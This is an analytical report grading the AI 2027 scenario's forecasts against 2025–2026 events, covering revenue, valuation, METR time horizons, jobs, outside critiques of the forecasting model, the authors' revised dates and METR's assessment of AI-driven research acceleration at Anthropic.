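**Revenue.** Anthropic became the company with the most revenue. Its annualised revenue (run rate) was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in May 2026 (Willison, 2026). It was above $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), and $81 billion as of October 31, according to the company's filing with the US securities regulator (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Anthropic therefore probably passed $55 billion in June, about 15 months after AI 2027 was published instead of the predicted 21, or 1.4 times the predicted pace.

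Run rates can overstate a fast-growing company's revenue, but Anthropic's booked revenue also supports the comparison. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $16.96 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year, which is still well above the checkpoint. The first three quarters add up to about $33 billion. Dean projected $45 billion for the leading company in 2026, and Anthropic will pass that if its fourth-quarter revenue is at least three-quarters of its third-quarter revenue.

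The result is less impressive if the grader sticks with OpenAI, the company used in the February grading. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July, which leaves about $35 billion for OpenAI. The scenario has its leading company at $38 billion in September, so OpenAI was roughly on schedule and Anthropic was far ahead. The scenario's wording allows grading Anthropic instead, since it describes whichever company leads. But a grader who takes the best company on every measure will get a higher score than one who follows a single company.

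**Valuation.** Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, a "fully diluted" valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That figure includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. The valuation briefly rose above $2 trillion when trading opened on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). The shares closed at $97, valuing the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*).

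A share price of $97 can give a lower total value than a price of $83 only if the two totals count different numbers of shares. With fully diluted shares, the closing price gives a value of about $1.75 trillion, and the other count gives $1.3 trillion. To reach $2.5 trillion by 31 December, the share price would have to rise another 43% on the fully diluted count or 92% on the other. If the value in AI 2027 had grown at a steady rate from $300 billion in April 2025 to that target, it would have passed $1.3 trillion in June 2026 and $1.75 trillion in September. That gives a pace of 0.74 or 0.89, which happens to match the range in the August regrading.

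The February list also says the valuation would make the company one of the most valuable in the world. That part came true. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth more than Walmart or Samsung and nearly as much as Tesla and Meta.

The steep climb in time horizon that the corrected path needed after 2025 hasn't happened. Todd reports that the 80% horizon on METR's test passed 3 hours in April and seemed on track for about 6 hours by the end of the year. Reaching three working weeks (120 hours) by then would have taken a doubling every six weeks from April, and the actual trend is closer to one doubling in eight months.

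Since early 2025, when AI's time horizon was 15 minutes, it has gone through about half the doublings needed to reach 120 hours. The delay in months is smaller than that suggests, because the predicted growth is fastest at the end. Long horizons are also hard to measure, as the AI Futures Project warned in February, because testers need tasks that take skilled people weeks. Companies may also have unreleased models with longer horizons. Still, measurement problems probably don't explain the whole gap between 6 hours and 120 hours.

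AI 2027's speed-up of 1.9 is for AI research as a whole, which nobody has measured directly. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's second trial, which found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2, as something like a lower bound for coding. They also cite a private estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of a 1.7 speed-up in the labour that goes into AI research. The speed-up in research progress would be smaller, because research also depends on computing power. On the August evidence, AI-driven acceleration was behind the scenario, although one estimate from November puts it ahead.

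### Has AI started to take jobs?

AI 2027 says of late 2026 that "AI has started to take jobs, but has also created new ones," but it gives no statistic or threshold. Todd wrote in October that AI had not yet had large effects on employment. That doesn't necessarily contradict the claim, which describes jobs being both lost and gained and so roughly predicts a flat total. The total would also be flat if AI had no effect at all.

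Suppose, with made-up numbers, that AI led American employers to cut 200,000 jobs in a year and create 150,000 others. A grader who counted the cuts would call the claim a clear hit. But the net loss would be 50,000 jobs out of about 160 million, or 0.03%, which is far too small to see in the national total, so a grader who looked at equally accurate unemployment data would find no effect.

Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI can be too high or too low. An employer with weak sales may blame AI because it sounds better to investors, while a company that uses AI and doesn't replace people who leave never announces a layoff. Surveys of AI use don't measure job losses, because a worker who gets help from AI with a task still has a job. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, above the 4% that most forecasters had expected.

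The claim about junior software engineers is narrower and easier to test, since a grader could compare them with experienced engineers in the same companies. But "turmoil" is still vague, because vacancies could collapse while graduate unemployment stayed low if graduates took other work. Some of any fall in hiring might also have happened anyway, because many technology companies hired too many people in 2021. A checkpoint such as "the number of programmers under 25 is 10% lower in December 2026 than in December 2024" would have settled most questions about what to measure, though it still wouldn't identify the cause.

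Based on the evidence from October, the general claim probably deserves a 1 out of 2 (ambiguous) on Spicer's scale. Someone who chose the statistic first could defend a 0 or a 2.

The same paragraph of the story also says the stock market rises 30% in 2026, which is much easier to grade. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended 2025 at about 6,850, so a 30% rise would take it to about 8,900. The web page of Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, which reported on Anthropic's filing in November, showed the index at about 7,630, up about 11%. It would need to gain another 17% by the end of December to reach 8,900.

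## Outside criticism of AI 2027's numbers

The gradings so far have measured events against AI 2027's own figures. Four critics have questioned those figures: a physicist who wrote a detailed critique of the model behind the dates, a blogger who re-examined the authors' scores, a forecasting group that had worked on the forecast and disagreed with it, and a writer who compared the scenario with data on how AI performs inside two companies.

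### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code for the team's forecast of when a Superhuman Coder would arrive. Most of titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) is about the simpler of the forecast's two methods, which started from METR's 80% time horizon, 15 minutes in early 2025, and extended it until it was long enough for a Superhuman Coder. Lifland thought that would take a horizon of 10 years of work, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

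Nobody knew what shape the curve would have, so the team split its weight among different shapes. It gave 45% to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Doublings | Months since the start | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 8.6 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 12.2 | 2 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
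| 20 | 39.5 | About 130 working years |
| 50 | 44.8 | About 140 billion working years |

The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total, which is always less than 45. The horizon therefore becomes infinite 45 months after the start, which is January 2029 if the start is April 2025. If every doubling had taken 4.5 months, the horizon on that date would be 256 hours.

In general, the curve reaches infinity after the first doubling time divided by the cut per doubling (here 4.5 / 0.1), whatever the starting horizon. titotal pointed out that an AI with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach infinity on the same date as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. A Reddit user ran the team's code with 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for a Superhuman Coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the simulations that used other curves took far longer.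 So the curve set the date regardless of starting horizon in only some of the simulations, but those simulations produced many of the early dates.

The required horizon also makes little difference to the forecast. On this curve, the horizon passes Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months of work after 29 months and Lifland's requirement of 10 years after 37. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long but adds only about eight months. With a constant doubling time, it would add 28 months.

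The 10% cut per doubling does matter. With a 5% cut, the curve reaches infinity in October 2032, and with 15%, in October 2027. The original model used exactly 10% in every simulation that followed this curve. Lifland let the figure vary in a revision dated May 2025. According to notes he and Jurkovic added to their forecast, this lengthened his timelines "noticeably but not greatly".

### What the team defended

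The team replied in the comments at the time, and at length in December 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. On the nanosecond test, the project said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doubling speed depends on the AI's ability, not the date. A forecaster starting at 7.5 minutes would use a first doubling of 5 months, which delays the date the horizon becomes infinite by five months. By the same rule, starting at 15 nanoseconds puts that date about 160 years away. This is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't address the 10%.

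The project also defended the idea that doublings get easier, and now thinks it should have given this more than 45% of the weight. An AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. METR made the same argument when it introduced the measure.

The project's other argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that learns these skills on one long project can use them on the next.

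titotal doubted both arguments. An AI with a horizon of a thousand years would already be extremely powerful, with no need for the curve to go on to infinity. AI also learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short jobs than of long ones. METR (2026) took a middle position in January. It accepted that there was a good argument for growth eventually becoming faster than exponential, but warned that the project's forecasts are highly sensitive to exactly how fast, and that there is little data on this.

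Lifland tried to check the 10% against his own sense of how hard long projects are, without looking at the percentages his answers implied. Comparing jumps of a few hours with jumps of a few weeks gave a cut of about 7% per doubling, and comparing weeks with years gave about 30%. He concluded that the curve was too steep at short horizons relative to long ones, but found no better curve that was as simple. The project's later model uses a median of 8%. In the example above, that change alone would move the date when the horizon becomes infinite from January to December 2029.

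Past data can't settle the shape of the time-horizon curve, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a supporting argument, that put the arrival of the Superhuman Coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never. The AI 2027 team said it liked this part of the critique.

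Later measurements don't clearly favour the curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. By Todd's figures, doublings took about four months each until April 2026 and have taken longer since.

### What the team corrected

titotal also found a plain mistake in the code. The model assumes that AI will speed up AI research more and more, in Lifland's version from 1.1 times at the start to 8.5 times when the Superhuman Coder arrives. The code filled in the values between by multiplying steadily, which gave a speed-up of 3.06 at the halfway point. titotal ran the formula backwards and found that it put the speed of research in 2022 at about 0.6, as if AI had been slowing researchers down before it began to help them. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had made progress on algorithms 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

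Lifland had meant to apply the steady multiplication only to the part above 1, which would grow from 0.1 to 7.5. That gives 1.87 at the halfway point and delays the median arrival date by nine months.

The team paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. In June it had said that titotal's points wouldn't significantly change its overall median, but it later added a note saying they plausibly would. After all the corrections, the method's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team calls this a substantial change, but a normal one in a young field. That's reasonable, though the median that readers saw in April 2025 matched the year of the story partly because of a bug.

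The team had preferred its second method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, the AI research test. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but titotal found that the simulations ignored it and used dates chosen by the forecasters. titotal first said that the write-up didn't list those dates, then acknowledged that it did. The project said the curve had informed the forecasters' choices, but agreed that the section had little point and attributed this to time pressure. Its later model has no RE-Bench step.

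Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought much of the dispute was about how closely a model should have to match past data. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he said titotal demanded too much in several places. That defence works for the choice of curve but not for the speed-up bug, which contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

### The published graph

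AI 2027 itself included a graph of the 80% time horizon rising to years of work by March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier. titotal noticed that the model used 10%, that the line on the graph matched none of the model's curves, and that the published code did not include the line. Lifland confirmed that the line was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. He then ran the model and kept the simulations in which the Superhuman Coder arrives in March 2027, as in the story. The published line was at the edge of their range.

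Months later the project found another error and apologised for it. The line should have made each doubling of the horizon 15% easier than the last, but the code did this for each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. With the horizon in seconds and the logarithm in base 2, doubling the logarithm takes the horizon from 8 seconds (2³) to 64 seconds (2⁶) and then to 4,096 seconds (2¹²), more than an hour. The resulting line was higher in 2025 than the intended one, but reached about the same place by the start of 2027.

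The line was higher in 2025 than the model's own central path, which affected how people judged the forecast. In April 2025, Alexander and Kokotajlo pointed out that OpenAI's newest models fell on the line. In August, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that METR had measured a horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. A reader replied that the line showed 4 hours by the end of the year and called the result strong evidence against the AI 2027 model. Because the line and the central path differ, the time horizon has two pace scores.

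The project says that using the higher line understated its case, since new AI models would have looked better against the forecasting model's real path. It's right about the direction of the error. But supporters and sceptics were both comparing new AI models with a line that the forecasting model hadn't produced, and readers who didn't run the code had nothing better to use.

### Newman and the 17% figure

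In his 2026 blog post *Is AI 2027 Coming True?* on Second Thoughts, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argued that the headline pace of 65% in the project's February scores mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centres. He considered AI research uplift the most important part of the forecast, and wrote that it was "only 17% of what they'd predicted".

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low score came mainly from their revised estimate of the starting point. Newman's wording also confused the level of uplift with the speed of its change. The 17% is how far uplift moved as a share of the forecast movement, and the level could be much closer to the forecast (half of it, in the made-up example used earlier). Lifland also misdescribed the score, writing that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a pace of 0.83 rather than 0.17. Since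 both Newman and one of the score's producers described it wrongly, other readers probably will too.

Newman added two corrections and said he should have contacted the authors before publishing. His broader point still holds, because an average can look good even when the one quantity that drives the scenario's takeoff scores poorly. However, Lifland called the estimate of that quantity an educated guess.

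Kokotajlo and Newman also disagreed about revenue. Kokotajlo considers it closely related to what AI can do in the real world, and revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast. Newman put the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion, which he called very high for such a young technology but very low for AI as capable as its test scores imply. He took the shortfall as a sign that the scores overstate what AI can do at work, or that businesses find it hard to use.

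Newman wrote that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect something messier make the same predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean there is no evidence to favor either view until then. Newman changed his sentence to say that the predictions don't diverge "much". If that is right, the early scores are still only weak evidence about 2027.

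A reader's question about company valuations revealed a smaller problem. Lifland read the story's figure for December 2026 as $3 trillion, but the project's February list gives $2.5 trillion. Anthropic's November valuation of up to $1.75 trillion is further behind if the higher figure is used.

### FutureSearch's later dates

FutureSearch is less of an outsider, since it contributed to the April 2025 timelines forecast. It used adapted versions of the same models and got later dates. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz gave the group's median for a Superhuman Coder as 2033, compared with 2028 for Jurkovic and 2030 for Lifland. FutureSearch's later reviews give its 2025 estimate as 2032, which seems to be the model's result before wider adjustments.

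Its reasons had more to do with companies and governments than with trend curves. It expected research bottlenecks, government intervention, and leading companies that put customers ahead of automating their own work. In October 2025, FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* checked the last of these company by company and found that only Anthropic was concentrating on speeding up its own research with coding agents. OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app, xAI and Meta were building companion chatbots, and Google hadn't changed much. FutureSearch thought a takeoff like the one in AI 2027 had become less likely, since Anthropic was also the company most likely to slow down for safety reasons, but it called the evidence "light".

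The argument looks weaker now because it relies on a trade-off between earning money and speeding up research. Anthropic, which now has more revenue than its competitors, sells the same kind of coding agents that its own engineers use.

In April 2026, Schwarz wrote in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that the scenario had felt far-fetched a year earlier but that many of its events now looked "scarily close" to reality. He admitted that he couldn't measure how many details were right, and some of the parallels he drew between the scenario and real events are weaker than others.

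| In the story | What happened | How close |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: training for coding also makes the model a good hacker | In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy | Close, some months late |
| Late 2026: the Defense Department contracts directly with the leading company | Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 | Close, more than a year early |
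| January 2027: the leading company keeps its new model inside a small group | In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to roughly 40 organisations | Partly, and early |
| May 2027: staff sympathetic to AI safety lose their posts or influence | In February 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a judge blocked it | A different kind of event |

The last row stretches the claim a good deal. The story is about individuals and their loyalty, while the real dispute was between a company and the Pentagon over the limits the company set on its AI. Schwarz also picked these examples because they matched, although he mentioned that China played a much smaller part than in the story.

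In the table, two of the closer matches came early, while most measures of AI's abilities were running late, so a single pace multiplier can't describe both. FutureSearch moved its median by only one year, from 2032 to 2031, although it found the parallels unnerving.

### Naam and task lengths at work

The newest criticism is about the time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published on 21 November by the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI's performance on research tasks inside the companies. Naam compared the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time with the length on AI 2027's path, and found the path 111 times too high for OpenAI and 114 times too high for Google.

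He made a similar comparison with an estimate of what METR's test would show. That estimate puts the best AI's horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times his central figure for OpenAI and 177 times his figure for Google. His figures therefore work out to workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Part of the gap comes from Naam's estimate of 26.7 hours, which is a conversion from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than a result from METR's own test. Todd's reading of METR's test was about 6 hours by the end of the year, which is 30 times 12 minutes, while 26.7 hours is about 133 times.

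Some of the remaining gap may come from whose working time is measured. METR times people who are new to the task, while an engineer at OpenAI knows the company's code and finishes sooner, so the same job counts as shorter. In its reply to titotal, the AI Futures Project guessed that horizons based on top experts are lower by a factor of perhaps 5. Adjusting for that would leave a factor of about 6. These rough figures suggest that much of the hundredfold gap comes from comparing unlike things.

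The factor of 6 could easily be real, because real work differs from test tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve other people. Test makers also prefer tasks that a computer can mark, which are the tasks AI companies train their models on most effectively.

METR has tried to measure the difference. The day before Naam's post, it released an update to its test, for which it had asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their time horizons kept growing exponentially on tasks with checkable answers.

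Horizons of a few minutes are hard to estimate precisely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. If workplace tasks follow the same pattern, a small improvement in reliability could raise a horizon from 10 minutes to 30.

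The level of METR's time horizons is uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Comparisons of growth are therefore safer than comparisons of level, so another of Naam's findings is a bigger problem for AI 2027's forecast. He reports that OpenAI's workplace horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company isn't much evidence, but if the slow growth continues, the length of tasks AI can do at work is not rising as fast as its test scores.

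In an addendum, Naam takes up three objections: that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he used, and that some workplace tasks are impossible. The impossible tasks could matter a lot. If, hypothetically, 25% of the requests inside a company can't succeed whoever tries them, because the data is missing or the idea is wrong, even a perfect AI would succeed only 75% of the time and would have no 80% horizon. Measuring the 50% horizon instead would avoid this problem.

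The objection about Anthropic is harder to settle because outsiders can't run Naam's comparison for the company most relevant to the scenario. AI 2027 describes the leading company, and METR reported in early November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The report was heavily redacted, and Naam says Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

As of 5 December, neither METR nor the AI Futures Project appears to have published a reply to Naam. The project had already reduced its reliance on the measure in August, when Lifland and colleagues added a simple model that uses uplift to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

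How long a hundredfold gap would delay the scenario depends on who is right in titotal's dispute with the team. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, AI needs another two and a half years to make up a factor of 100. On the curve that reaches infinity, starting from Jurkovic's 1.5 months, it needs about eight months. Only someone who accepts that curve can therefore dismiss most of Naam's criticism.

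### Events, model or measure

None of the four critics bases their case on the scenario's events for 2025 and 2026 not happening. titotal criticizes the model used to date the events, and the model's flaws would remain even if full coding automation arrived in March 2027 as written. Those flaws also don't affect the pace multiplier, which needs only a published schedule, however it was produced. Newman and Naam question the measures, which does affect the grading. If the benchmark horizon is a poor guide to work inside companies, then hitting or missing that checkpoint is only weak evidence of how close automated coding is.

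FutureSearch disputed the dates, but events have since moved it closer to the AI 2027 team's view. A fifth critic, Tadepalli (2026), objects to a later step in the scenario. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* accepts much of the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but says this bears only on the automation of AI research. Going from automated AI research to AI that matches top experts in every field may depend on collecting data outside AI research, and none of the checkpoints due so far tests that.

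## How the authors moved their dates after publication

AI 2027 was published in April 2025, and its authors have revised their forecasts every few months since. They moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In November 2026 all of them forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, the year takeoff happens in the scenario.

The longest record is for AGI, which the authors treat as the same as TED-AI. The AI Futures Project collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts from posts and survey answers.

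| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
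| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's first two medians are rough estimates that Lifland worked out from Kokotajlo's answers on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI matching human intelligence by 2040 at 30%, and later at 40%. The November 2020 figure is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. The April 2026 figures come from the project's statement that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

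The forecasts for coding and AI research are a separate series, and the milestone changes partway through.

| Date of forecast | Person | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman Coder | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
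| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All authors | SAR | Probably in 2027 |

The headline dates were 2027, then about 2030, then 2027 again, but they refer to different milestones. The Automated Coder (AC) is the easiest of the three and SAR is the hardest, so forecasting SAR in 2027 is bolder than forecasting AC in 2027.

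### Later dates in 2025

Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He did so partly because critics had found errors in the April model, and partly because experienced programmers in METR's trial took longer with AI than without it.

In August, Kokotajlo moved his date to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly accepted. Greenblatt (2025) explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been decent arguments for very fast progress that year, which could have meant AI completing eight-hour programming tasks with a 50% success rate by August. Instead, the length of task AI could complete at that rate was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run.

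Greenblatt became less confident in early dates even though progress had sped up by about 50%, because he had thought a much bigger jump was possible.

### The AI Futures Model

The largest change in method came in December 2025, when the project replaced its April model with the AI Futures Model. The new model put full coding automation about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumes that AI speeds up research less in the years before it can do all of the coding.

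The model projects the growth of "effective compute", which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Making algorithms ten times as efficient has the same effect as using ten times the computing power. The model converts effective compute into a time horizon, and AC arrives when that horizon reaches a level the forecaster has chosen. As AI becomes more capable, it does more of the research, so effective compute grows faster and AI improves faster still.

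The time horizon required for AC strongly affects the forecast date. In December, Kokotajlo thought AC needed a horizon of 3 years of work, while Lifland's figure was about 125 years, which is 5.4 doublings longer. Both thought a doubling took about 5.5 months at the time, so at a constant rate this difference alone would make Lifland's date two and a half years later, about the gap between their AC medians. The effect is smaller in the model because later doublings can be quicker.

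Each author also adjusts the model's output by hand. In January 2026 Lifland put AC about 1.5 years later than the model's date. He put TED-AI 1.5 years earlier, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and the wider economy. Kokotajlo's intuition pointed to earlier dates than the model's, but he concluded that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

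Some readers objected. One commented under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the move from 2027 to 2031 was drastic enough to lose the team some trust, and asked why anyone should believe forecasters who didn't trust their own thoughts. The reader also asked whether anybody could test the new model before 2031 or the arrival of an automated coder, and wanted smaller predictions, each with a forecaster's name on it. That request is fair, because a model with a median date and a wide range gives a grader much less to check than AI 2027 did.

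### What newspapers reported in January 2026

The "move from 2027 to 2031" that several publications reported was only partly real. The AI Futures Project listed articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that made this mistake, and also criticised the *Washington Post*.

Most of these articles compared the old modal year, 2027, with a new median or with the new model's output. The mode is earlier than the median in this kind of forecast, so the comparison exaggerates the delay. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's median had moved about three and a half.

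Several articles also implied that the authors had once been confident about 2027. Most of them mistook the dates on the new model's website for Kokotajlo's view, but the site was using Lifland's settings, which give later dates.

The project accepted part of the blame because it hadn't made its old medians or its new mode prominent. The website already explained whose settings it was using, but the project changed the default to Kokotajlo's and added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the foreword of AI 2027. It didn't mention that the title "AI 2027" was also likely to make readers remember the year 2027.

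A different mix-up appeared in November, in the summary of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. According to the summary, the SAR forecast moved five months earlier. The authors actually think AI-driven progress is five months ahead of their story. Kokotajlo's SAR forecast moved by more than that, from about the end of 2028 to some time in 2027.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

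The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" METR had issued a new version of its time horizon test, and the newest models, including Claude Opus 4.6, continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Going from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings. If each doubling takes the same time, that is about 60 months at the old rate and 44 at the new one.

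Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AC would need from 3 years to 1 year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes another 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate. This part of the change was a judgement about how good an AI needs to be, which measuring time horizons could not have settled. The project also gave some weight to company researchers' repeated claims that automated research was near, although other researchers disagreed.

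In August, Lifland and colleagues added two ways to estimate the date of AC that don't use the time horizon. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed this growth would soon slow.

The other method, which they prefer, uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it includes AI speeding up its own development.

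The date is sensitive to the starting value for coding uplift. The same calculation gives May 2029 if uplift was 1.2, the top of the range in METR's second trial, and September 2027 if it was 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizon, uplift and revenue, gave him almost the same date, and he took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. He chose his numbers before calculating the results. But he chose them for all three methods, so the estimates aren't independent, and the authors acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

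The August post also changed what the forecasts mean. The team's earlier documents had implied that its dates allowed for regulation and other non-technical delays. The authors hadn't thought much about this, though, and some had been leaving such delays out. They decided to assume in all later forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

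The November revision was much bigger, and its main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

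METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, which includes models the company hasn't released. The index had been rising by about 15 points a year, but from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its assumptions, such as how to estimate the difficulty of the test questions, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

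Including models from all developers lowered the result to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. It found that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably helped at the end of 2025, but guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

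Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence was confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and to say that its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. It added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

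Some other evidence suggests that the figure is near 2. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

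### How the authors got from METR's estimate to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times its old rate, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which makes the total 1.72.

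They concluded that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027, even though the uplift of 1.7 is lower than the scenario's 1.9 for the end of 2026. The scenario's figure covers only research on algorithms, while the 1.7 covers all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips. AI doesn't speed up that part much, so it must be speeding up the research by a factor of more than 1.7.

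If half of normal progress comes from algorithms and half from more computing power, and METR's 80% is right, then different readings of METR's figures would imply roughly these speed-ups in research.

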